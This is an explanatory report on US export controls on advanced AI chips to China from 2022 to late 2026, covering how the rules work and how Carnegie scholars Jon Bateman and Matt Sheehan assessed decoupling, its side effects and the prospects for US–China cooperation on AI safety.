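# Carnegie Endowment scholars on chip export controls, decoupling and US–China cooperation on AI

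## Background: the authors, the chip controls and the question of cooperation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on and the machines that make those chips. Over the same years people in both countries have discussed whether the two might cooperate on the dangers of AI, and their governments held talks on the subject in 2024 and 2026. A few scholars at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, have written about both the restrictions and cooperation, and about whether a country can withhold a technology from a rival and still agree with that rival on how to govern it.

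The industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded the Endowment in 1910. It takes no institutional position on policy, and its scholars publish their own views on chip controls under their own names. Three of them matter most here. Jon Bateman, of the Technology and International Affairs Program, published a long report in April 2022 on how far the United States should cut its technology ties with China. He sorts the American debate into three camps. Matt Sheehan, of the Asia Program, studies how China makes its AI policy. Scott Singer co-directs Carnegie's China AI Initiative, and in 2026 he and Sheehan made proposals for a US–China dialogue on AI safety.

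### Why chips can be restricted

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications, most of which can run at the same time. An ordinary processor does only a few at once, while the specialised chips designed by Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD do many thousands. No single chip is enough for a leading model, so developers link thousands of them in data centres, where the chips constantly exchange results. A developer's computing power, which people in the field call compute, therefore depends on both how fast each chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with the others.

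Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in China at 95 percent. This is partly because most AI programmers build on Nvidia's CUDA software platform, and a customer who leaves it has to solve again many problems that CUDA already solves. The supply chain behind the chips is also concentrated. Three US-based companies lead the market in chip design software. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's best products. The Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron make some of the machines used in the factories, and South Korea's SK Hynix has roughly 60 percent of the market in the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center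 for a New American Security (CNAS). Every advanced chip factory in the world uses American equipment, which often needs the supplier's own engineers on site to keep it running. A government with authority over a few of these companies can therefore cut off a buyer that has no other supplier, at least for some years.

### Licences, lists and foreign-made goods

American export controls usually require a licence rather than banning exports outright. A firm that wants to ship a controlled item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the system, and BIS decides under a published review policy. BIS rejects nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" it weighs each one on its facts. The decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, perhaps the most disputed in the history of the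 chip controls, legally moved one class of chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

Some export controls apply to a product or destination, and others to a customer. The Entity List applies to customers, naming foreign organisations that may receive US-origin items only under licence. A listed organisation can get around it by buying under another name. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end server chips to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university later built world-leading supercomputers with the same banned chips because shell companies could still buy them. Something similar seems to have happened on a larger scale a decade later. In late 2024 researchers found that the Chinese company Huawei had probably used a firm called Sophgo as a front to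 obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so the rule can reach almost any advanced chip, including one that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. Lists and licences alone would ordinarily give the US government little control over such a chip. A factory that ignores the rule may lose its own supply of American machines. The United States had already used the rule against Huawei's chip-design arm, HiSilicon, and drove it out of the market for several years.

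### What the October 2022 controls restricted

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration used these instruments together and aimed them at China as a whole. CSIS attributes the change of target to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of making the best commercial technology available to the armed forces. If the military can draw on any company, a list of forbidden companies won't keep chips away from it.

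Under the chip controls, a seller needed a licence, with a presumption of denial, for any chip that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-rate condition was meant to restrict chips for large data centres while leaving on sale those that work alone, such as in a games console. The rule applied to every buyer in China, even an American company running a data centre there, and the foreign direct product rule extended it to every seller in the world.

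On its own, the ban on Nvidia might have sent customers to Chinese chip designers, who had struggled to find them because Nvidia's products were better. CSIS accepts this and interprets the rest of the controls as a way to prevent it. The rules barred factories anywhere from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers without a licence, and barred them from making any chips for the 28 or so Chinese chip-design and supercomputing organisations already under the strictest restrictions. Chinese designers could still turn to factories at home, so the controls also covered the equipment those factories would need. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the threshold was roughly the 16-nanometre generation. This was far from new, as Intel had been mass-producing 14-nanometre chips since 2014. Similar thresholds applied to the two main kinds of memory chip. Chinese factories already past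 these thresholds, such as the 14-nanometre plant of the manufacturer SMIC, also lost access to some older equipment. The last restrictions covered American components that China might use to build its own chipmaking machines.

The controls also barred US individuals and companies from helping with the restricted exports, or passing on the know-how, without a licence. Chipmaking machines need constant attention from their suppliers, so CSIS expected some existing Chinese production lines to slow down or stop. It added that China had been buying equipment well beyond its needs in anticipation, and that nobody yet knew how much difference the stockpile would make.

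Earlier American policy had aimed to keep China about two generations behind in chipmaking. The think tank interpreted the new policy as an attempt to push China below the level it had already reached, and described it as "strangling with an intent to kill". Bateman and Sheehan each published their own assessments of the controls soon afterwards.

### Changes from 2023 to December 2026

Nvidia responded to the two-part threshold by selling China the A800 and then the H800, whose slower connections kept them below one of the two limits and so outside the rule. In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed as a condition, which brought both chips under control. It also added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips to the Entity List, with a foreign direct product provision that required foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) to get a licence before supplying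 them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the firm takes delivery outside China.

Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export it there, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

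In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite an estimate that it is about six times as powerful as the H20, though it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. An exporter must certify, among other things, that sales to China won't delay American orders, that total shipments of a chip to China won't exceed 50 percent of those to US users, and that the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. A presidential proclamation the next day added a 25 percent tariff on imports of the H200 and one AMD chip. The tariff acts as a charge on exports to China because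 the chips must go from Taiwan to the United States for laboratory testing, and incur the tariff there, before they go on to China. CNAS suggests that the detour may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

CNAS estimated that the cap would allow China the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, compared with Chinese production equivalent to about 390,000 in 2026. The production figure is an average of two widely differing estimates, and CNAS warned that real output could be much higher. Trade seems to have stayed well below the cap, partly because of decisions in Beijing. Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, under Chinese import licences granted case by case, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import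 licenses*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The January policy remains in force.

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on them over the internet in, say, Malaysia. Controls written for physical shipments across borders deal badly with this. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The House of Representatives later passed a Remote Access Security Act to make clear that export-control law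 covers cloud computing. In November 2026, BIS issued an interim rule, which has been in force since the 19th. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the interim rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the rule works. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 H200 chips, based on their published specifications, which is a small cluster by leading developers' standards. Linked data centres count as one. Operators who already serve Chinese customers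 above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered users, and it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

Congress may soon impose stricter chip controls than the administration has. Three bills are on course to join the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) summarises the bills in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The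 Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment, but would first give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. The White House opposed the bills in the summer, Semafor reported, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. None was law as of 5 December. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee on 3 December that computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China.

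### Two ways controls could bear on cooperation

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope for an international compute regime, an agreement among states to monitor or limit the computing power that goes into the most capable systems. They focus on compute because chips are physical objects that few firms make and that inspectors could count, which is hardly true of algorithms or data. The same qualities make chips suitable for export controls.

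The chip controls might help to build such a regime in two ways. To enforce them, the United States has to find out where chips are, who uses them and in what quantity, and a treaty on compute would require the same information. Nvidia has already written software that can identify the country where some of its chips are running. Tang and Tran report that early versions of such tools are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, enough to flag a suspicious chip but not to find the building it is in. The controls might also give the United States leverage. If China wants chips that only the United States and its partners can supply, Washington could offer to ease the restrictions in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, a bargain sometimes called chips for safety. The leverage lasts only as long as China depends on those chips, and Tang and Tran argue that each new layer of monitoring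 may shorten that period.

The controls may also obstruct an agreement. Chinese leaders may conclude from them that American talk of governing AI is a cover for containing China. A proposal to count chips or cap training would then look like the same policy in another form, and a cap agreed while the United States is ahead could look like a way to keep it ahead. On this account, the controls give Beijing a reason to refuse inspection and to spend heavily on its own chips, which would leave foreign governments with less to monitor and less to bargain with. The two mechanisms can operate at the same time, even through the same piece of equipment. An American official may see a location tracker in a Chinese data centre as the beginning of treaty verification, while a Chinese official may see it as a foreign surveillance device.

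## April 2022: Bateman's case for limited decoupling

*U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (Bateman 2022) came out on 25 April 2022, less than six months before the October controls. The US government was already restricting Chinese technology on many fronts but had no agreed idea of where to stop, and Bateman tried to supply one. He uses "decoupling" to mean a partial reduction in technology ties, of the kind under way since the mid-2010s, and writes that only "a few radical voices" wanted a complete separation. He thought the government could do too little but was more likely to do too much. He had come to Carnegie from the Defense Department, where he was special assistant to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. Sheehan and others commented on his drafts.

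### Three camps

Restrictionists think technology ties are zero-sum and favor China. Bateman's restrictionists include Senator Tom Cotton, who proposed a "research blockade" and sweeping controls on high-end chips; many national security officials; and some human rights groups that object to American help for Chinese surveillance. Restrictionists fear complacency most, because they believe the United States has only a short time left to prevent Chinese dominance.

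Cooperationists, whose greatest fear is overreaction, think that both countries gain from the ties and that America gains a great deal. They include chip companies with Chinese customers, internet pioneers who don't want a divided network, and progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who warns that confrontation with China feeds militarism and bigotry at home and makes it harder to cooperate on global problems.

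Centrists see costs and benefits on both sides and a lot of uncertainty about each. Many of them work in Washington think tanks, and their slogan is "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies and open trade in the rest. They accept some decoupling but want it to be selective and agreed with allies. They most fear that the government won't be able to manage it, because officials would have to understand complicated supply chains, work closely with private companies and get past the gridlock in Congress.

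Bateman belongs to the third camp. He admits that the classification is crude and that people don't describe themselves with these labels. He places American policy in early 2022 between the centrists and the restrictionists. He perhaps flatters the centrists a little by crediting them with trying to combine the best insights of the other two camps. But the fear he assigns to them is also a serious objection to their policy, which requires more skill from the government than either alternative.

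### Offence first, defence to buy time

Bateman bases his case for the centrist strategy partly on uncertainty. Nobody in 2022 could say how China's intentions would change or what AI would do to the economy and to war, so he advises policymakers to keep their options open until they know more. He even treats the heated debate among the camps as a reason for caution. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a restrictionist who believes the chance to stop China is about to disappear has no reason to think waiting is safe.

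He partly addresses that objection by dividing policy into offensive and defensive measures. Offensive measures build up America's own technology through steps such as funding research, improving scientific education and strengthening competition among technology companies. He wants most of the effort to go into offensive measures because the United States has much more influence over its own technology than over China's. These investments would also leave America better prepared if the two countries separate, and help its companies compete in a shared market if they don't.

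But research and education take many years to produce results. Defensive measures, such as export controls and investment bans, work quickly, and the president can often impose them without Congress. Bateman would use them to gain time in industries where China seems close to "unique, strategically significant, and long-lasting advantages". He would otherwise use them sparingly, because they reduce the foreign sales that fund American research, deter harmless activity, and may achieve nothing if another country will sell China the same thing.

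The strategy therefore depends on the investments being made, which an agency that issues export controls can do little to ensure. In his conclusion, Bateman warns that without domestic reform the United States would waste the time gained through its restrictions.

### How decoupling could run out of control

Until about 2022, the US government had largely set the pace of decoupling, while Beijing and most companies reacted. Bateman thought this could not last, because each new control gives others reasons to cut more ties. He describes four ways this happens.

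The first is that people leave before the government forces them to. In July 2020 the Justice Department announced the indictment of six Chinese researchers on charges of hiding their links to the Chinese military. More than 1,000 other Chinese researchers then reportedly left the United States. An unnamed American official told the *Washington Post* that nobody had expected so many. James Mulvenon, who has written extensively about Chinese technology threats, doubted that the United States had ever had 1,000 Chinese researchers with active military links, and thought that many people from state institutes and universities may have left for fear of losing their fellowships. The Justice Department later dropped the charges against five of the six, but still counted the departures as a success for deterrence.

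Bateman argues that the episode shows the government can't predict the side effects of its own actions. An official's admission of surprise is good evidence for that narrow point, but the evidence on the size of the harm is weaker. Some of the 1,000 may have had other reasons to go home in the first summer of the pandemic, and it is hard for outsiders to know how many were doing work the United States would have wanted to keep.

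Vague rules do similar damage more slowly. The Trump administration barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to "military-civil fusion" but did not define which ties counted, and more than eighteen months later the government had still not published its criteria. Analysts at Georgetown University estimated that the ban would affect 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, but they had little confidence in the figure because it depended so much on how officials interpreted the phrase. Bateman argues that this uncertainty keeps students from applying and universities from admitting them, even when an official would have granted the visa. After a few years, good students may go elsewhere by habit.

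Bateman also considers Chinese retaliation. Beijing had mostly responded in kind, for example by creating an "unreliable entities list" after the United States made more use of its Entity List. But he describes one exchange that escalated. Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok, citing data security. Less than a year later, Beijing cited similar reasons when it pressed the ride-hailing company DiDi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Several American senators then used DiDi's case to argue for removing all Chinese companies from American exchanges sooner. China could also take stronger measures, including limiting exports of rare earth metals, which many advanced technologies need and which China nearly monopolises.

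Restrictions on China are hard to undo because American politicians look weak when they lift them, and Congress often turns a president's temporary measures into law. Biden kept Trump's tariffs and the special foreign direct product rule for Huawei, though both were very controversial when Trump introduced them. The controls also change who lobbies. An American firm that resells Chinese products may go out of business and stop arguing for trade. A company such as Palantir, which sells data software to the security agencies, benefits from the rivalry and has become a strong advocate of decoupling.

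Each of these mechanisms is plausible, and Bateman gives at least one real example of each. But in 2022 one could only guess whether together they would produce a runaway process. Elsewhere in the report, he concedes that the controls had not yet sent US–China trade into a "death spiral", and he expects the fear of mutual damage to restrain both governments somewhat.

Bateman proposes keeping controls narrow and explaining publicly where they end, so that companies and foreign governments, including China's, don't have to assume the worst. Officials dislike this because people can use a published limit to work out how to get around it, as Nvidia later did with its A800 chip. Bateman replies that secrecy also does harm, which the government tends to ignore because it consists of research and trade that never take place.

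### A test for economic controls

Some controls aim to protect American industry rather than the armed forces. For these Bateman proposes that officials look for technologies that rate highly in three respects:

- **Economic value.** The technology may become a leading export, produce the largest companies of the future or affect many other industries.
- **Defensibility.** A country that gets ahead can stay ahead for a long time, perhaps because newcomers face high costs or because users want to be where other users already are.
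- **Urgency.** China could achieve lasting dominance within about five to ten years unless the United States acts.

Bateman's clearest case is equipment for 5G networks. Countries were buying these networks within a few years of each other and would keep them for a long time, so the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE could have established themselves almost everywhere at once. He judges the American campaign against them "reasonably successful". Several major countries decided against Chinese equipment, which gave engineers time to develop O-RAN, an open-design alternative to a single supplier's system.

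Bateman would deny China only the most advanced chip technology and go on selling it ordinary chips, because American chip companies earned much of their revenue in China and most experts thought the country was still about a decade behind in key parts of design and manufacturing. He supported Trump's pressure on the Netherlands to block exports of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the very fine circuit patterns on the most advanced chips. He thought that with these machines China could have moved well beyond its existing abilities to 5- and 7-nanometre production. He also approved when Biden let American firms sell car chips to Huawei.

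It isn't clear that blocking the lithography machines passes Bateman's own test. If China was a decade behind, it was hardly about to dominate the industry, so the urgency condition seems to fail. His argument is really one for preserving a lead while it is still large. That may well be sensible, but a restrictionist could use the same reasoning to justify far broader controls than he wanted.

Bateman is much more doubtful about controlling AI itself. Even if AI transforms every other industry, he argues, a lead in it is hard to defend. Researchers publish their methods, and algorithms and training data are fairly easy to copy or steal, so controls on AI research or software would often fail. He also saw no clear sign that China was about to dominate the field, and thought that at best it might gain a modest lead in areas such as facial recognition. He makes an exception for two bottlenecks: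 advanced chips and the small number of outstanding scientists and engineers, whom he would rather attract than exclude. He wrote this seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but he drew the same distinction that made chips the target in October, between hardware that a government can withhold and knowledge that it mostly can't.

Bateman suggests that the United States should probably keep the economic test confidential and continue to give each control a national security justification, even where economic competition first prompted it. Openly restricting trade in valuable industries, he reasons, would invite the charge that the country was breaking World Trade Organization rules. This advice is hard to reconcile with his wish for the government to reassure Beijing about its intentions. Chinese officials who suspect that American talk of security is a cover for economic containment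 would be partly right if the government used a secret economic test.

### AI and the military balance

Military advantage is the strongest reason for controls. Bateman accepts it in principle but doubts that it will apply to AI soon. He writes that the outcome of a war over Taiwan in the next few years would depend on factors like China's skill at amphibious landings, Taiwan's readiness to fight and the position of American forces, and that AI "would certainly not be decisive". An analysis of Chinese military contracts had found that the most promising uses of AI so far were back-office work such as intelligence analysis and predicting when equipment needs maintenance. Bateman expects AI to take many years, perhaps decades, to become a key factor in the balance between the United States and China.

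Because Bateman expects the competition to be very long, he argues that a control that delays China briefly while weakening American research does more harm than good. He also argues that any control is less likely to hold the longer the competition goes on. He considers "AI" as a whole too broad a category to restrict, and wants the Defense Department to identify particular Chinese capabilities that would change the outcome of a particular battle and ask for controls on those.

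Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, disagreed in the report's foreword with Bateman's view that AI warfare was a long way off, writing "I'll take the other side of that bet". Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which warned that America was unprepared for the AI era. He gave no timetable of his own, but if AI were to matter in war within a few years, even a short delay to China's progress might be worth large sacrifices, and the case for patience would be much weaker.

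Bateman also noticed a change in US policy on Chinese supercomputers. For decades the United States allowed sales for civilian use and refused them for military use. By 2022 the Entity List covered nearly every major Chinese organisation in the field, including ones that also worked on weather forecasts and medicine. He wrote that the government had in effect moved from opposing military supercomputing in China to opposing all Chinese supercomputing, without saying so. He worried that this might obstruct joint work on climate models, and he urged the Biden administration to review its chip restrictions with such effects in mind. More generally, he advised against greatly expanding technology controls at that time.

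### Climate cooperation and bargaining chips

Bateman's main example of cooperation is work on climate change, which he fears technology controls could damage in two ways. First, barriers to Chinese solar cells, wind turbines and batteries would slow the move away from fossil fuels. Second, he writes, the measures against Huawei and TikTok helped convince many people in Beijing that the United States wanted to contain China's whole economy. Those people might then see a proposed cut in emissions as another attempt to hold back China's growth. Targeted controls would cause less suspicion, he argues, and so improve the odds of joint work on global dangers.

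As evidence that Beijing links climate to other disputes, Bateman quotes a warning from September 2021 that climate cooperation could not remain an "oasis" if the rest of the relationship was a desert. He attributes it to China's climate envoy, but the speaker was Wang Yi, the foreign minister, talking by video link to the American climate envoy, John Kerry. Carbon Brief (2021) reported this from the official Chinese transcript and The Japan Times (2021) from a ministry statement. The correction slightly helps Bateman's argument, because Wang was responsible for the relationship as a whole and his words are therefore stronger evidence of the link.

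But a warning made during negotiations is also a bargaining move, and later events only partly support it. Later that month, the Justice Department resolved its charges against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, which allowed her to return to China from Canada. Two Chinese scholars told the *South China Morning Post* that this would make Beijing more willing to cooperate, and within weeks the two governments had a new climate agreement. Bateman treats this as a sign that concessions on technology can help. But the tariffs and the main restrictions on Huawei were still in force when the two governments signed, so controls on that scale had not prevented cooperation.

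Bateman's list of shared dangers covers climate change, pandemics, financial crises, supply-chain disruptions and cyber incidents, but not AI safety. When he discusses AI in connection with military power and strategic industries, he treats it as something for the two countries to compete over. His argument about suspicion could apply to AI safety without much change, but his argument about clean technology could not. Restricting solar cells holds back a remedy for climate change, whereas restricting advanced chips may hold back the systems that people worried about AI consider dangerous.

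Bateman asks whether the United States should use technology controls to win concessions on other issues, as Trump did in his trade talks with China. As a personal gesture to Xi Jinping, Trump lifted restrictions on ZTE, which the United States had punished for violating sanctions on Iran and North Korea. He also suggested that he might spare Huawei. Bateman thinks this made sense in theory, because a rare chance to change China's economic practices was worth more than strict enforcement against one company. But Trump settled for Chinese purchases of farm goods and better access for American financial firms, and got little on subsidies or forced technology transfer. Many observers, in China and elsewhere, concluded that the Entity List was a political tool that had little to do with security.

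He therefore advises the president to forbid such bargaining except for "a handful of supreme priorities", of which he names only climate change. On climate, he would consider either tightening controls to gain leverage or loosening them to make a deal easier, but only after asking the intelligence agencies and the negotiators how likely Beijing was to offer something valuable in return. Others later discussed trading chips for safety in AI. That bargain might qualify as another exception, or might not need one, since his rule concerns bargaining over unrelated matters, and advanced chips are closely related to the risks of the AI systems that run on them.

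## October 2022: how Bateman and Sheehan judged the chip controls

In April 2022 Bateman had advised the US government not to expand its technology controls much further. When it did so in October with new chip controls, he responded within a week in *Foreign Policy* with "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China". Sheehan published his own assessment on 27 October. Bateman objected to the scale of the controls and to how Washington had imposed them, while Sheehan mostly asked whether they would work. Sheehan did not mention AI safety or talks between the two governments, and Bateman's objections were economic and diplomatic.

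### Bateman's charge of disproportion

Bateman thought the October 2022 controls had settled the argument among his three camps, writing that the restrictionists "have won the strategy debate inside the Biden administration". He argued that the rules, more than any earlier measure, showed "a single-minded focus on thwarting Chinese capabilities".

Bateman called the measures disproportionate because the government justified them by military and intelligence concerns, while most of the damage would fall on China's economy. Washington had also barely consulted partner countries and companies, which he took as proof that it cared more about hobbling China than about the diplomatic or economic harm. He expected this attitude to produce "a continued march toward broad-based technological decoupling". The article *US waging ‘unilateral’ economic and tech war to halt China’s rise* on Geopolitical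 Economy Report, a site hostile to American foreign policy, quoted him at length as an insider admitting to economic warfare. Bateman did use that phrase, but he did not oppose chip controls as such.

The rules on selling chips were fairly consistent with Bateman's April report, which generally doubted controls on AI but made an exception for advanced chips. The thresholds covered only chips suited to large data centres. The rules on making chips fit the report badly, because they covered technology well below the leading edge and disrupted factories that were already running. Chipmaking equipment easily meets two conditions of his test for economic controls, value and defensibility, since a handful of firms make tools that take years or decades to develop. It fails the test's urgency condition, as did the lithography ban he had supported.

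But the narrower rules he prefers also have a problem. Military customers had already used shell companies to get around the bans on selling to them, and a countrywide rule doesn't depend on identifying the real customer.

The harm from such a rule falls largely on civilians, and Bateman made a similar point in a December 2022 talk, summarised in NSI's *US-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022). He advised the Defense Department to use its influence carefully, because restrictions on technologies with both military and civilian uses would heavily affect civilians. He said that cooperationists had almost disappeared from politics and that the Entity List held four times as many Chinese companies as in 2018. But he also said that the government had done more on the offensive side in 2022 than ever, through the CHIPS Act and the Inflation Reduction Act, which put public money into American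 chip factories and clean technology. Congress had therefore enacted much of what he had most wanted in April, just as the administration abandoned the restraint he had asked for.

### Sheehan's account of the bet

Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, describes the controls as an attempt to escape a trade-off. Selling China advanced chips makes it stronger today, but refusing to sell them gives it a reason to build its own industry, and the United States loses its leverage once China has one.

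The trade-off comes from how the industry improves its products. Chip designers, factories and toolmakers refine their work together through repeated feedback, so each needs good partners. Before October 2022, most advanced Chinese designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, and Chinese factories bought foreign machines whenever possible. Chinese factories and toolmakers therefore had few good domestic customers. By allowing this trade, the United States had kept China's chip companies from learning from one another.

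A ban on chips and machines would push those companies to work together. In Sheehan's account, the US government was betting that two further restrictions would more than cancel the benefit. It cut off the specialised parts, such as precision lasers and mirrors, that Chinese toolmakers bought from American firms. It also kept out American engineers, whose skill comes from decades of practice and can't be written down. By then the Chinese industry had hired many engineers from the United States, South Korea and Taiwan into well-paid jobs, much as Taiwan had recruited engineers from abroad to build its own industry decades earlier.

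Sheehan made separate forecasts for three periods. Over the first one to three years, he expected a "truly devastating" effect on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. He thought the country would probably have to go back to older chips as its stockpiles ran down.

Sheehan expected the effects to remain deep from the fourth year to the tenth, but thought China would probably start to find other sources of machines and parts. He expected these to come less from Chinese toolmakers than from foreign companies that redesigned their products to remove the American content. There was a precedent in satellites. After Washington restricted exports, the American share of the market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent a decade later. Smaller allies rely more on trade with China than the United States does and don't see themselves as competing for global dominance, so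 Sheehan expected their companies to want, at the least, products whose sale only their own governments could veto.

Sheehan called the effects beyond ten years "deeply uncertain". He was one of the analysts who had warned that Chinese companies that survived the first shock might emerge strong and completely free of American controls, but he conceded that this warning involved a great many technological, economic and political unknowns. He thought the controls could still fail after a very successful start.

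### The defenders' case

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS analysis of the controls, had also worked at the Defense Department. A week after the rules came out, Collier (2022) remarked in *Xi Jinping's tough choices in the chip wars* that Allen and Bateman had similar backgrounds but had reached opposite conclusions. Allen trusted the restrictions on machines and parts to keep the chip ban from helping Chinese chipmakers. Sheehan described the same bet with less confidence.

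Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave a broader reason for the controls. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), by the Carnegie scholars Phillips-Robins and Tan, recounts his announcement that in certain foundational technologies the United States would no longer settle for a lead of a generation or two and would try to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". He told The Wire China, in *Walling Off China* (2025), that the most advanced AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender. If he is right, even very large economic damage might be worth accepting, and Bateman's complaint about proportion is much weaker.

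Much of the disagreement depends on Bateman's April forecast that AI would be slow to affect the military balance. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* defends Trump's later loosening of the controls on a similar condition. It argues that the United States has to weigh its other interests, such as global market share, against the advantage that controls protect.

By 2026 defenders of the controls could also point to results. Asia Times' *America’s chip export controls are working* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China made only 1 to 4 percent as much AI computing hardware as the United States in 2025 and would make 1 to 2 percent as much in 2026. According to Asia Society's *America’s Technology Siege Is Working*, SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, and its yield, the share of chips that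 work, is about a third of TSMC's. Asia Society also counts Chinese companies' reliance on inferior hardware and rented foreign chips as a success because it sees the aim as causing friction, a much lower standard than the "intent to kill" that CSIS saw in the policy in 2022.

### Chinese retaliation

Bateman had named rare earths in April 2022 as one of China's stronger means of retaliation, and Beijing did eventually use them. According to Liu (2025), in *China's Long Economic War*, Beijing responded directly to a chip control in December 2024, banning exports of several metals to the United States immediately after the Biden administration issued new restrictions on advanced chips. But when Beijing restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, it was responding to Trump's threat of huge tariffs.

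In autumn 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. Beijing responded with sweeping new controls on rare earths, though Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, attributes that response partly to tariffs. The October 2022 controls may have made Beijing more willing to retaliate, but each of these countermeasures had a more recent and more obvious cause.

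The two governments agreed to a one-year truce, and Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule, partly to maintain the supply of Chinese rare earths. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, argues that the rare earth controls "spooked" the Trump administration into a technological détente that may sacrifice long-term advantage. Bateman's worry that each blow would lead to another has held up less well than his concession in April that fear of mutual damage would restrain both sides somewhat.

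### Chinese chipmaking and AI after four years

Chinese chipmaking had not gone backwards by October 2025, when the first of Sheehan's three periods ended. In 2022 SMIC's best-known advanced plant worked at 14 nanometres, and the company now has an expensive 5-nanometre-class process. But Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, cites public estimates that, after adjusting for performance, American firms would produce at least twenty times as many AI chips as Chinese firms in 2025 and at least fifty times as many in 2026. Huawei does not expect to match Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, until late 2027. Sheehan was therefore wrong about the direction of Chinese technology but closer to right about how little China could produce.

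These figures are rough. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000.

China's access to foreign chips never collapsed. Its companies bought the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, used their stockpiles, smuggled some chips and rented others abroad. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the rules tightened in 2023. According to Tan, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

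This makes the quality of Chinese AI hard to use as evidence against the controls, or as proof that chips matter less than Washington thought. China's best open models were only some months behind the leading American systems in late 2026, but many Chinese models were built with American hardware. Their success is therefore better evidence of leaks in the controls than of what China can do without Nvidia. Chinese developers also consistently say that a shortage of chips is their main constraint.

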